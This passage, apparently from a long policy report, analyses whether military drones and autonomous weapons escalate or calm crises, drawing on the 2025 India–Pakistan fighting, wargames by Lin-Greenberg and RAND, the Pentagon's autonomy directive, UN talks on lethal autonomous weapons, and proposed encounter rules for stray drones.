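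Drones probably had little to do with how the crisis ended. American diplomats carried messages between the two sides, and neither government wanted to continue fighting. BASIC's *Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026) stresses that both sides feared nuclear war and that each was confident the other would not force a humiliating defeat on it.

### Number, range and price mattered more than autonomy

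The Harpy's ability to choose a target radar without an operator probably helped to keep Pakistani radars switched off. Otherwise, autonomy seems to have mattered little. If an operator had approved every Harop strike, Pakistan would have suffered the same damage and feared a larger attack just as much.

Pakistan had enough drones to test Indian defences along the entire border in one night. Indian press reports described most of them as basic models that cluttered radar screens and hid better ones. India's drones had the range to reach Karachi and Lahore, so it could do so without sending a pilot. Drones on both sides were cheap enough that each country could lose dozens and send more the next night.

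The large numbers of drones also endangered airliners. Pakistan kept its airspace open during the attacks, and Indian officers showed a flight-tracking image of an Airbus that landed at Lahore at 21:10 while India's air defences were on high alert. They accused Pakistan of using airliners as shields and said India had held back to protect them. Whatever Pakistan's motive, the same combination of airliners and nervous air-defence crews had led to the destruction of flight 752 near Tehran.

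### What both armed forces have bought since

India has bought longer-range drones in much larger numbers. After the fighting, an industry group expected it to spend up to $470 million on drones over one to two years, about three times the earlier rate. By June 2026, a single round of orders was expected to total more than $2 billion (The Express Tribune, *India set for $2-billion drone order in biggest buy, industry body says*, 2026). In July, India approved a $5.46 billion package that included loitering munitions, missiles and electronic warfare systems (The Express Tribune, *India approves buying $5.46 billion in military equipment*, 2026).

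The Indian army has also created new formations, called Shaktibaan and Divyastra, which will receive loitering munitions with a range of more than 100 km (Rana (2026), in *Army inks Rs. 1,577 crore deals for long-range suicide drones*). In October it took delivery of 450 smaller Nagastra-1R munitions, its largest single batch so far, from an emergency order placed after the conflict (Rana (2026), in *Army inducts 450 desi kamikaze drones in largest single batch yet*).

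Less is public about Pakistan's purchases. Pakistan assembles the Turkish-designed Yiha-III, a loitering munition it used on 10 May, and a Pakistani source told Reuters that it could build one in two to three days. Analysts expected Pakistan to work more closely with Turkey and China. In *Drone War*, written for a Pakistani think tank, Ahmad (2026) regards the drones of 2025 as a success because they lowered the political threshold for action without risking crewed aircraft. The lower threshold is also a concern for crisis stability.

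India's army had received 100 Agniveg drones by June 2026, and they could make the next exchange harder to interpret. The Week's *Peacekeeper-Agniveg* (2026) describes a jet-powered drone with a range of 180 km and a speed of 450 km/h, built to resist jamming and spoofing. Lahore is about 25 km from the border, so an Agniveg could reach it from there in a little over three minutes, compared with more than eight for a drone flying at 180 km/h.

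White observed that in 2025 both militaries seemed to rank artillery as the least escalatory weapon and ballistic and cruise missiles as the most, with drones in a "murky middle ground". Officials already used "drone" and "missile" loosely. A radar crew with three minutes to identify a small jet may not be able to tell whether it is a drone or a missile.

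## Do drones make crises escalate? Arguments and experiments

The disagreement over India's and Pakistan's drones is part of an older debate about whether drones escalate crises or calm them. Both sides could be right, since the argument that drones escalate crises is about how autonomous weapons behave, while the argument that they calm them is about how people react to losing a machine.

### How speed might reward a first strike

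The physicist Altmann and the international relations scholar Sauer argue in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017) that autonomous weapons make crises more dangerous. Their argument mainly concerns swarms, groups of drones that coordinate their movements without an operator.

The argument that autonomous drones make crises escalate begins with speed. A remotely piloted weapon has to wait for a signal to reach its operator, for the operator to think, and for the command to come back. A weapon that skips those steps has an advantage in a fight, so armies come under pressure to give up human control even if they would rather keep it. Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, said in 2016 that the United States would not let machines make lethal decisions, but conceded it might have to reconsider if a rival did.

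This is a good description of air combat and missile defence, where a second can decide who survives, but it fits cheap strike drones less well. Armies in Ukraine automated the last part of the flight mainly because jamming cut the link to the operator, and a drone attacking a parked truck gains nothing by choosing it in a tenth of a second instead of three.

The next premise is that nobody can test in advance how rival systems will interact. An army can test its software against copies of itself and guesses about the enemy's, but rivals don't share their code. Suppose country A's drones spread out whenever another drone comes within 500 metres, to avoid collisions, while country B's drones treat a group that suddenly spreads out as about to attack. Each rule is sensible and would pass its own side's tests, but when the two swarms first meet on patrol, A's drones spread out and B's open fire.

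Mistakes of this kind would then spread before people could stop them. Altmann and Sauer suggest that a swarm might mistake a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame and counter-attack within a split second, because drones that wait may not survive. During the Cold War, training tapes loaded by accident and sunlight reflected off clouds both produced false warnings of nuclear attack, but people had time to check them because missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers took hours. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) cites a count of 1,152 moderately serious false alarms in American warning systems between 1977 and 1984, nearly three a week. A program with a 99.9 per cent chance of correctly dismissing each alarm would have had a 68 per cent chance of acting on at least one.

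Altmann and Sauer think the last step, the temptation to strike first, arises because a swarm attack combines three properties. It risks no soldiers, costs little and is hard to stop because it comes from many directions at once. They concede that none of these would change much alone.

In Schelling's terms, runaway errors raise *p*, the chance of an attack that no government ordered, and swarms raise *h*, the gain from surprise. His condition for peace was that *p* stays below 1 − *h*, so both changes narrow the gap between *p* and that limit. If *h* is 0.5 and *p* is 0.1, *p* is well below the limit of 0.5. Peace still holds if only *p* rises, to 0.25, or if only *h* rises, to 0.8, which lowers the limit to 0.2. If both rise, *p* is above the limit and each side does better to attack.

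How much *h* rises depends on what a first strike can destroy. Thousands of cheap drones spread across a country in sheds and lorries are poor targets. The victim could still hit back, so a surprise attack would gain less than one against a few large air bases. Radars, parked aircraft and command posts are more vulnerable. Altmann and Sauer worry most about swarms that attack nuclear forces or their antennas and sensors. An attacker might not be confident of disarming its rival this way, but Altmann and Sauer expect the mere possibility to make nuclear-armed states more nervous.

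In June 2025, Ukraine smuggled more than 100 small drones into Russia in lorries and used them to attack bombers of types that can carry nuclear weapons. Russia responded with conventional strikes. Because the two countries were already at war, this is weak evidence about whether drones would escalate a crisis in which neither side has yet fired.

### The comparison with stock-market crashes

Altmann and Sauer's evidence that rival programs can run out of control comes from commerce. In April 2011 the price of an out-of-print biology textbook on Amazon reached $23.7 million. One seller's program kept its price just below the other seller's, while the other's program kept its price about 27 per cent above the first. Each round of updates raised both prices by about 27 per cent, even though neither program was faulty. At that rate, a $100 book passes $23 million after 52 rounds. Automated trading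 also played an essential part in the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices suddenly collapsed.

A similar calculation gives the condition for a runaway exchange between weapons. Suppose each automatic attack sets off an average of *m* automatic counter-attacks. If *m* is 0.5, one false alarm leads on average to two attacks in all (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on). If *m* is 0.9, it leads to ten. Once *m* reaches 1, the exchange continues until something external stops it.

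Escalation between drones would face several checks that don't exist in a market, including travel time. A trading program can place thousands of orders a second, but a drone has to fly to its target. Two swarms 2 km apart, flying at 180 km/h, could reach each other's positions in 40 seconds, which is too little time for a phone call between capitals. A Shahed launched from 300 km away at the same speed takes an hour and 40 minutes. That would give governments time to hold back a second wave, even if they couldn't recall the first.

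Drones also run out, because a one-way drone can attack only once, while a trading program can buy and sell all day. If each side has 200 in the air, the automatic part of the battle ends after at most 400 attacks. To continue it, someone has to order crews to bring up, arm and launch more drones.

This protection depends on requiring people to approve launches. If an army built launchers to fire automatically when its drones were attacked, its whole stock could be launched as part of the chain reaction. The closest existing parallel is automated air defence, where software already runs much of an interception and a missile or interceptor drone takes seconds or minutes to reach its target.

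Markets are safer than armies in two other respects. Exchanges have circuit breakers, rules that suspend trading when prices move too fast. During the 2010 crash, a five-second pause in one important futures contract was enough to steady prices. Altmann and Sauer point out that no authority could impose such a pause on two states. The exchanges could also cancel some of the strangest trades afterwards, which is impossible with a military strike.

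The comparison therefore supports the fear that drones patrolling close to each other could start a short, violent battle that no one ordered, but not the fear that machines would fight a war to the end by themselves. Leaders would have to decide how to respond to the battle. Stopping would be fairly easy if the drones had destroyed only one another, but much harder if they had sunk a ship with its crew.

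### When the lost aircraft has no crew

The opposite argument is that losing a drone gives a government less reason to retaliate. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) distinguishes practical reasons for retaliating, to prevent further attacks and protect the government's reputation, from emotional ones, anger and a desire for revenge. Losing a drone does less military damage than losing an aircraft and its crew, and it makes people less angry. He calls the result "remote-controlled restraint".

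His opening example is a pair of incidents in 2015. In October Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian warplane, and Russia then bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The United States also mobilised large forces in 1969 after North Korea shot down a reconnaissance plane with 31 Americans aboard. A government can also keep quiet about a lost drone, which is difficult when its rival can show a captured crew member on television.

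Drones might also calm a crisis before anyone fires. Lin-Greenberg describes a proposal by the analysts Mahnken, Sharp and Kim for "deterrence by detection", in which constant surveillance makes it hard for a state to prepare an attack in secret. This would reduce the gain from surprise and reassure a nervous government if it could see that its rival's tanks were still at their barracks. A state can also show its interest in a disputed island by patrolling it with drones, without putting a pilot within range of the other side's missiles.

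Some supporters of autonomous weapons add that a machine has no instinct for self-preservation, so its designers can program it to hold fire until it has confirmed its target. Human crews may shoot first to protect themselves, as the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado did. This advantage is real but depends on the designers' choice. An army that expects to lose any drone that holds fire will be tempted to program its drones to shoot first.

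### Iran's shootdown of June 2019

On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down an American RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone worth about $130 million, near the Strait of Hormuz. Tension was already high because the United States had withdrawn from the agreement limiting Iran's nuclear programme. Iran said the drone had been in its airspace, and the United States said it had been over international waters.

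President Donald Trump wrote on Twitter the next day that he had called off strikes on three sites ten minutes before they were due. He said a general had told him that about 150 people would die, which was "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone". He had told reporters that a crew on board the drone would have made "a big, big difference". The United States carried out a cyberattack instead. The World (2022) concludes that, because the aircraft was a drone, the crisis did not become a wider war.

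That is probably the main reason, since Trump gave it himself. But the loss of a machine still brought the United States, by his account, within ten minutes of killing about 150 people. His advisers had prepared the strikes knowing that no American had died, and another president might have let them go ahead.

An Iranian commander said that a crewed American patrol plane with 35 people aboard had been flying near the drone, and that Iran had chosen not to fire at the plane. If so, Iranian officers deliberately picked the target less likely to start a war. This kept the crisis smaller than it might have been, but they might not have fired at all if the crewed plane had been the only target.

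People decided to fire, people planned the retaliation, and one person cancelled it, so autonomy did not affect the outcome. The public still lacks an agreed account of where the drone was.

### Seven games about one lost aircraft

Lin-Greenberg tested his argument with wargames, exercises in which people play out decisions in an invented conflict. His 28 participants all had military experience, and half had worked in air defence or drone operations. He assigned them at random to seven teams of three to five people.

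Each team acted as an American planning staff. In the scenario, a country called Katunia was in a territorial dispute with an American ally. It had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft with a missile over the ally's territory, and the wreckage had fallen in Katunia. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone, while the other three learned that it was an MC-12, a crewed plane used for similar missions, and that its crew of four had died. Everything else was identical. The teams had 30 minutes to recommend a response to their commander, and observers recorded the discussions.

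| | Lost a drone (4 teams) | Lost a crewed aircraft (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Planned to send forces to the crash site | 1, if easy | 2 |
| Wanted to weaken Katunia's forces | 0 | 3 |
| Feared that retaliation would escalate | 4 | 2 |
| Worried about looking weak | 3 | 2 |
| Expressed a wish to punish | 0 | 2 |

The drone teams joked about their loss, and one team agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator." But they still proposed diplomatic protests, fighter escorts, a higher state of alert or a show of force, and one team threatened strikes if it happened again. They worried about looking weak roughly as often as the other teams did, but thought they could avoid it with milder responses.

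Only seven teams took part, but all three with crewed aircraft recommended strikes and none of the other four did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference and three teams would have recommended strikes anyway, the chance that they would be these three is 1 in 35, or about 3 per cent.

A survey of 158 American officers separated the effect of a crewed aircraft from the effect of four deaths, which the games could not do. Each officer read a similar story and picked one of five responses, from doing nothing to a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average, the officers chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived and was captured or rescued. Officers therefore seem to treat an attack on a crewed aircraft as more serious in itself.

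The design has limits, several of which Lin-Greenberg acknowledges. All the players were American, and none had to answer to voters. They faced a scripted rival that never responded to their move, so the games measured only the first step of a possible escalation. The players also knew for certain who had fired and at what, whereas a real government may spend the first hours of a crisis finding this out.

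### Cheap to lose, cheap to send

The restraint argument also has a problem, which Lin-Greenberg recognises. If losing a drone matters little, governments will send drones where they would not have sent pilots, and rivals will shoot at them more readily. In another of his games, players were more willing to fire at a rival's drone. *The Remote Revolution*, Boston University's account of a talk he gave there, reports his conclusion that drones make conflict more frequent but generally less intense.

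Whether drones reduce escalation overall depends on how often they are lost as well as on how people respond to each loss, and wargames have measured only the response. Suppose a government flies ten crewed missions a year near a rival's border. The rival shoots down 5 per cent of the aircraft, and 60 per cent of those losses lead to retaliatory strikes, which gives 0.3 rounds of strikes a year. If the government flew 100 drone missions instead, the rival might shoot down 10 per cent because it expected less trouble. Even if only 5 per cent of those losses led to strikes, there would be 0.5 rounds a year, more than with crewed aircraft, although each loss would be only a twelfth as likely to escalate. With 30 drone missions, there would be 0.15.

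Some evidence suggests that the number of missions would rise. In *Proliferated Drones*, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes an exercise it ran called Game of Drones, which explored how different actors would use drones. Woodhams and Borrie report that the exercise showed a range of states were more likely to carry out armed missions with drones where they considered crewed flights too costly or too risky for the pilots.

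The two sides may also disagree about how serious a drone flight is. Woodhams and Borrie cite research in which American military policymakers regarded the loss of one of their own drones as quite different from the loss of a crewed aircraft. They were much less sure that they would treat a foreign drone in American airspace differently from a crewed intruder. If other governments think the same way, each will underestimate how serious its own drone flights seem to the other side, which makes inadvertent escalation more likely.

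That asymmetry showed in February 2018, when Israel shot down an Iranian drone in Israeli airspace. Israel then bombed the Iranian sites in Syria that it believed the drone had come from, and lost an F-16 during the strikes, apparently to a Syrian missile. Iran's drone had no crew, but the response to it led to the loss of a crewed aircraft. In July, Israel struck the Syrian army after a Syrian drone crossed the Israeli border.

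Sending drones to defend an ally may signal less commitment than sending crews. A state that sends a crewed warship shows that it is prepared to lose sailors there, which it can't show by sending a drone boat. An attacker may test a commitment that it thinks is half-hearted, which is one reason to doubt that replacing crews with machines will always make a crisis safer.

### RAND's game with autonomous forces

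*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) similarly concludes from a wargame that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones. The game was set in a future conflict in which China, the United States, Japan and South Korea all had large numbers of autonomous systems. It was a single exploratory game, with no comparison group like Lin-Greenberg's.

An article by the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, recounts the moves in the game. Japan and the United States held a naval exercise near the disputed Senkaku Islands and made their ships' missile defences fully autonomous, while China only watched. A Chinese artificial-intelligence system then sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, which bewildered the American players. The blockade failed, and China turned to submarine warfare, in which an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship sank.

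Japan and the United States sent anti-submarine forces, and China shot down some of their uncrewed aircraft. The two allies responded by sinking a Chinese submarine with its crew, causing the game's first deaths. China fired missiles at the American and Japanese fleets, which withdrew after suffering casualties. When the game ended, the American side was considering an attack on China's aircraft carriers.

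RAND's summary states that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. The Sasakawa article instead stresses misunderstanding and the players' low inhibitions about attacking machines. The sequence of moves fits the second reading better. China's one-ship blockade confused its opponents because they couldn't guess why a machine had chosen it, not because it happened quickly. China's players could regard an uncrewed cargo ship and uncrewed aircraft as low-risk targets. Fast decisions may have mattered within individual moves, but the first deaths came when the Japanese and American players chose to sink a crewed submarine.

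The game therefore suggests that using drones restrains escalation only up to a point. Each attack on a machine seemed tolerable by itself, but together the attacks led the other side to kill people. Lin-Greenberg similarly writes that repeated attacks could provoke stronger responses, especially from a state with few drones to spare.

RAND also compared mixtures of people and machines. It judged escalation less likely when people make the decisions and machines do most of the fighting, because people can reconsider and losing a machine creates little pressure for revenge. The dangerous combination is machines making the decisions while people are exposed to fire. In the game, Japan and the United States were closer to the first arrangement and China to the second. The drawback of the safer arrangement was that it left China to decide when the conflict would escalate.

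Players also changed their systems' level of autonomy to show resolve, much as a government might put its forces on alert. Schelling's account of brinkmanship suggests why this appeals to a state: giving up some control puts pressure on its rival by making the situation more dangerous for both sides. But a ship's missile defences look the same from outside whatever their level of autonomy, so the rival might miss the signal, disbelieve it, or learn of the change only when the software fires. RAND also expects machines to be poor at understanding human signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate.

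### Newer experiments and what carries over

Much of the recent experimental work on AI in crises tests software as an adviser or a player, not as a drone's guidance system. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compares 107 national security experts with language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute, and conclude that why such players escalate is still unknown. These experiments are relevant to whether a government should let software recommend a response to a drone attack, but they don't show what happens when drones choose their own targets.

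The Atlantic Council's *Aquatic Tiger* (2026) is a wargame about long-range autonomous underwater drones in a conflict over Taiwan. The drones looked promising for surveillance before a conflict, for dealing with mines and for swarm attacks in narrow waters, but they were vulnerable in the shallow Taiwan Strait. *Aquatic Tiger* concludes that they are useful but not decisive. The game examined military value rather than escalation. Still, a weapon that doesn't decide the outcome gives less reason to strike first than Altmann and Sauer feared.

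Other recent assessments are cautious about the size of the danger. Kempkey and colleagues judge that autonomous systems and shorter decision times are somewhat likely to escalate proxy wars, in which great powers back opposite sides. They are less sure of the size of this effect, which may be small. They note that dozens of Cold War proxy conflicts never led to direct war between the superpowers, but ask whether leaders will still have hours to decide, as they did then. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, sees a great deal of hype in claims that military AI will transform deterrence.

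Lin-Greenberg's players dealt with one remotely piloted aircraft, and RAND's players dealt with forces that did not yet exist. Neither group faced the situation that worries governments in 2026, in which hundreds of cheap drones steer themselves and some of them stray into the wrong country. Some of the findings apply to that situation better than others.

Governments' restraint after losing a drone is probably the finding that best carries over to cheap drones. A Gerbera costs far less than a Predator and nobody expects it to return, so governments should feel even less pressure to avenge its loss. Russia did not retaliate militarily when NATO pilots shot down its drones over Poland and Romania, which is consistent with this.

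The finding does not extend to the country that a drone hits, because the drone in Lin-Greenberg's games was the target of the attack. By his own reasoning, anger depends on who has died, so deaths caused by a drone should provoke as much anger as deaths caused by a bomber. The lack of a crew makes restraint easier for the side that sent the drone, but it does not reduce the other side's grief and anger. If a self-guided drone strikes a barracks by mistake and kills ten soldiers, the closest match in the experiment is the loss of the crewed plane, after which every team recommended strikes.

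The finding about speed applies only to some systems. The Sasakawa article classes loitering munitions among weapons slow enough for people to stay involved in decisions, as long as their link to the weapon works. Automated air defences and interceptor drones leave far less time. If one side in a crisis uses cheap drones and the other uses automated defences, the defender's software is therefore more likely than the attacker's to act before anyone can intervene.

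Neither test examined the effect of doubt about the cause of an attack. A useful experiment would tell every team that a neighbour's drone had killed ten soldiers and vary only the explanation. Some teams would learn that a commander had ordered the strike, some that the software had chosen the wrong target, and some that nobody knew the cause. The experiment would need many more players. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between, say, 30 and 60 per cent of teams recommending retaliation, a researcher would need about 42 teams for each of the three versions, or roughly 500 people in teams of four. A survey would be cheaper, but officers would answer alone, without colleagues to talk them into or out of a strike.

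## Rules on human control and on drone incidents

Governments could reduce these dangers with rules on human control, which limit what software may decide in an attack, and encounter rules, which govern how armed forces behave when their ships and aircraft meet or when a weapon goes astray. Diplomats have spent more than a decade on human control and much less time on encounters. Yet as far as anyone has shown, the drones that came down in Poland and Romania either flew toward preprogrammed locations or drifted off course, so a ban on autonomous target selection would not have kept them out.

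### What the Pentagon's directive requires

Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012, sets out American policy. The January 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (U.S. Department of Defense), requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each target.

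Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before troops receive it. They must check that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator for further input. Developers must test it against an enemy who adapts, and the directive lists jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure.

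Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this review. One exemption covers supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks, provided they are meant to hit objects and not people. Automated air defence, which has shot down friendly aircraft by mistake, can therefore be exempt from the strictest check. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Michael Horowitz, then in charge of the policy, told reporters in 2023 that the directive did not prohibit any particular weapon or cover early research, according to Breaking Defense.

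A drone with target lock is exempt too, because the directive classes it as semi-autonomous if an operator picks the target and the software only steers. The operator may also pick a "specific target group", such as one formation of tanks, and let the software choose among them. A model of tank does not count as such a group. The software found in Zaporizhzhia would be hard to classify, because propane tanks are a type of object, but the propane tanks at a particular petrol station could pass for a specific group that a person had chosen.

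A rival can't tell from the outside whether a weapon is semi-autonomous or fully autonomous. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons can operate fully autonomously, and only doctrine and policy make them semi-autonomous. A commander could switch them to fully autonomous use overnight without modifying the hardware.

A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. In a letter to the defence secretary a week later, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, warned that a hasty revision could endanger American and allied troops if it shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement. The deadline passed in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon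 has issued a new version. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports on a committee's draft defence bill that would write the phrase about human judgement into law, which would make it harder to drop but would not clarify its meaning.

### Ukraine's ban

Ukraine doesn't allow its drones to choose human targets by themselves in the final stage of an attack. Tom's Hardware describes this ban without citing a law or a military order, so its exact limits are uncertain. As reported, the ban covers attacks on people but not on vehicles, yet most military trucks have a driver. It is therefore unclear whether the ban applies when software finds a truck 150 km behind the front and attacks it without anyone's approval.

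In June 2026, officials mentioned talks with defence companies about looser rules, but no outcome is publicly known. The ban makes drones less effective under jamming, because a drone that loses its link before anyone has approved a target must abort its attack. The ban may still prevent some mistaken attacks, but it can't do much to reassure Russia, which has no way to check whether Ukraine obeys it.

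### What the Geneva text would ask of a drone

The main international talks on lethal autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts spent three years drafting possible rules and adopted a report by consensus in early September 2026.

The *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier draft by the GGE on LAWS, describes such a weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage" a target without intervention. A drone that searches a road for military trucks fits this description, but an FPV drone with target lock does not.

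The agreed text would not ban the searching drone. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a later meeting, records the group's chair summarising the text. Users would have to exercise enough control and judgement to comply with the law of armed conflict, and be able to understand the weapon's likely effects in the circumstances. A commander could meet that standard more easily on an evacuated stretch of front than on a road full of refugees.

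A draft from the last session also called for assurances that only a human could change the weapon's target and mission parameters, and for a way to deactivate or neutralise the weapon. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep both provisions. A drone without an antenna can't receive an order to switch off, though its makers might argue that a timer is enough. Turkey said for the record that it understood the text not to require constant direct human control, according to a United Nations transcript.

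The final version is weaker than the drafts. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and others removed references to design and development, ethics, predictability and reliability. They also narrowed the text from international law as a whole to the law of armed conflict. The narrower scope matters for crisis stability because a crisis often comes before any armed conflict, when rules on how to fight lawfully do little to help two governments avoid fighting.

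### Two more years of talks

By September, 76 states supported negotiating binding rules. Seventy of them were members of the convention, about 55 per cent of its membership, but the convention works by consensus, so one government can block negotiations. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed opening negotiations at the review conference in November.

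On 21 November the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The experts will report back that year. The decision doesn't mention a legally binding instrument, so the result could be a treaty or a set of optional guidelines.

Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, describes the week's talks. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, kept out observers such as the European Union and blocked formal negotiations, so delegates met informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. EU diplomats said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts. Supporters of a treaty softened their demands in the final hours because they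 feared leaving with nothing.

Russia had argued in September that existing law already covers these weapons, that they could reduce the harm done in war, and that each state should decide for itself how to keep them under human control. Existing law does cover them in part, since it already bans attacks on civilians with any weapon. But it doesn't specify how long a drone may search or how well its users must understand its software, so a state that thinks a rival's choices on these matters are reckless has no agreed standard to appeal to.

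Even a binding treaty would be hard to police. Inspectors can count missiles, but a drone that needs a person's approval may be physically identical to one that doesn't, and a software update could remove that requirement in minutes. A treaty could still change what armies buy, how they train and what a court can ask after a mistake.

### Incidents at Sea, and a drone with no crew

Rules on how forces behave when they meet are easier to check than rules on human control, because each side can see what the other does. In May 1967 the American destroyer Walker collided with Soviet warships twice in two days in the Sea of Japan. Five years later the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea agreement.

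The agreement requires ships to stay out of each other's formations and not to aim guns, missiles or torpedo tubes at passing vessels. Pilots must approach the other side's ships and aircraft with great caution, and must not simulate attacks or perform aerobatics over ships. The two navies announce dangerous exercises in advance and meet every year to review complaints. The agreement does not set minimum distances or limit weapons. It addresses accidental and inadvertent escalation by prohibiting actions that look like the start of an attack.

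The 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement defines aircraft as crewed ones only. On 14 March 2023 two Russian Su-27 fighters intercepted an American MQ-9, a large surveillance and strike drone, in international airspace over the Black Sea. The Russian pilots dumped fuel on the drone and flew in front of it, and according to the United States one fighter hit the drone's propeller. The drone's operators then brought it down in the sea. Russia denied any contact and said the drone had lost control after a sharp manoeuvre, but American video shows the fuel and a bent propeller blade.

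The Russian behaviour would have violated the agreement if the drone had carried a crew, according to War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident* (2024). Autonomy played no part, since operators were flying the MQ-9 remotely and the Russian pilots chose to harass it. Nobody outside Russia knows whether the pilot who hit the drone did so deliberately. The United States protested, published its video and resumed its flights, a mild response much like those Lin-Greenberg's players chose.

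Changing the definition would protect drones from harassment, but it would not by itself make them comply with the agreement. The agreement places duties on commanding officers, and a drone that has lost its link has nobody in command. If a warship signals to an uncrewed boat by light or radio, the boat needs either a connected operator or software that can recognise the signal and turn the boat away. Russia might also ask why it should give more protection to surveillance drones off its own coast.

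### Rules for drones that stray

*Uncrewed but Confident* proposes that the United States and China extend their existing agreements to uncrewed craft, adopt standard signals for them, keep armed ones out of certain zones, and find a way to show that a craft is out of control. Russia and NATO, or India and Pakistan, could adopt similar measures. The table compares these measures with limits on autonomous attack.

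| Rule | Danger it addresses | Could a rival check it? | Would jamming defeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves each target | Accidental escalation | Hardly ever | Yes, if approval comes late in the flight |
| Incidents at Sea rules for drones | Accidental and inadvertent escalation | Yes, by watching | Partly, because a drone without a link may ignore signals |
| Markings and identity signals | Uncertain attribution | Yes, but a sender can fake them | Painted marks no, radio signals yes |
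| Hotline for stray drones | An accident that looks deliberate | Partly, against radar tracks | No, but the sender may not know the drone is lost |
| Exclusion zones near borders | Accidental and inadvertent escalation | Yes, by radar and wreckage | Partly, by spoofing |
| Self-disabling | Accidental escalation | Only from captured drones | Not if it depends on a clock |

Markings would have helped most off Bulgaria, where governments took a week to establish who had built the boats that sank the Contship Jet. They would have helped less in Poland, which knew at once that the drones were Russian but not why they were there. The rule works mainly for states willing to be identified, because a state that wants to deny an attack will leave its boats unmarked.

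A signal for lost control has a good precedent at sea, where a ship that can't steer shows two red lights, one above the other. A jammed drone could broadcast a similar signal. A spoofed drone usually would not, because it can't detect that its position is wrong unless it checks it against another source. An attacker could also fake the signal so that defenders hold their fire.

#### Who phones whom

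Hotlines don't depend on the drone's radio, so jamming at the front can't block them, but governments must be willing and accustomed to using them. On 9 March 2022, India accidentally launched an unarmed cruise missile that came down more than 100 km inside Pakistan. The two armies had a hotline, but Pakistan complained that nobody had warned it, and India did not publicly admit the error until two days later. By contrast, in September 2025 Belarus told Poland about approaching drones that were not its own.

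A drone flying at 180 km/h that goes off course 60 km from a border reaches it in 20 minutes. If its crew takes five minutes to notice the error and headquarters needs another ten to contact the neighbour's duty officer, five minutes remain before the drone crosses the border. If the drone sends nothing back, the crew may not notice at all.

A hotline can also make silence more alarming. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that an incoming drone was sent deliberately. Its neighbour phones in 80 per cent of accidents, and also in 20 per cent of deliberate incursions, as a ruse. A call lowers the chance that the incursion is deliberate to about 10 per cent, while the absence of a call raises it to 63 per cent, although the neighbour may not know its drone is lost. A standing arrangement to report every drone that fails to return, even hours later, would help governments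 interpret silence.

#### Keeping away from the border

A 1991 agreement between India and Pakistan keeps combat aircraft at least 10 km from the other country's airspace. A similar zone for armed drones would be the easiest of these rules to verify, because radar shows who has entered it. It would also reduce inadvertent escalation by giving officers a clear line.

The zone has to be wider than the drone's likely error. A spoofed drone can stray 30 km in ten minutes, so a 10 km zone would prevent incursions caused by careless routing but not those caused by every navigation error. A wider zone would require the attacker to give up more targets. A 30 km strip along the Romanian border would put Ukraine's Danube ports off limits to Russian drones, which is a good reason for Romania to want it and for Russia to refuse. NATO's dispute over firing above Ukraine raises the same question of how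 wide a zone should be for the defending side.

#### Weapons that go dead

States accepted the principle of self-disabling weapons in a 1907 Hague convention, which requires drifting naval mines to become harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lose control, and torpedoes to become harmless once they have missed. The convention's language closely fits an explosive boat drifting toward a gas platform, although lawyers could argue over whether the boat is a mine, a torpedo or neither.

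For a flying drone, the equivalent is a timer or an area limit that disarms the warhead and ends the flight. The drone still falls on something, but it does far less damage. Spoofing can defeat an area limit but not a timer. The sender loses little, since a drone that has flown well past its expected arrival time is unlikely to hit its target.

Scenario exercises discussed in War on the Rocks suggest that all these encounter rules may be ineffective in a full-blown crisis, when uncrewed craft might themselves help to keep things stable. That is an argument for agreeing on the rules early and starting with ones that states would follow out of self-interest. Rules that help keep drones from landing in the wrong country are one example, since few commanders want that to happen.

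### If every strike needs a radio link

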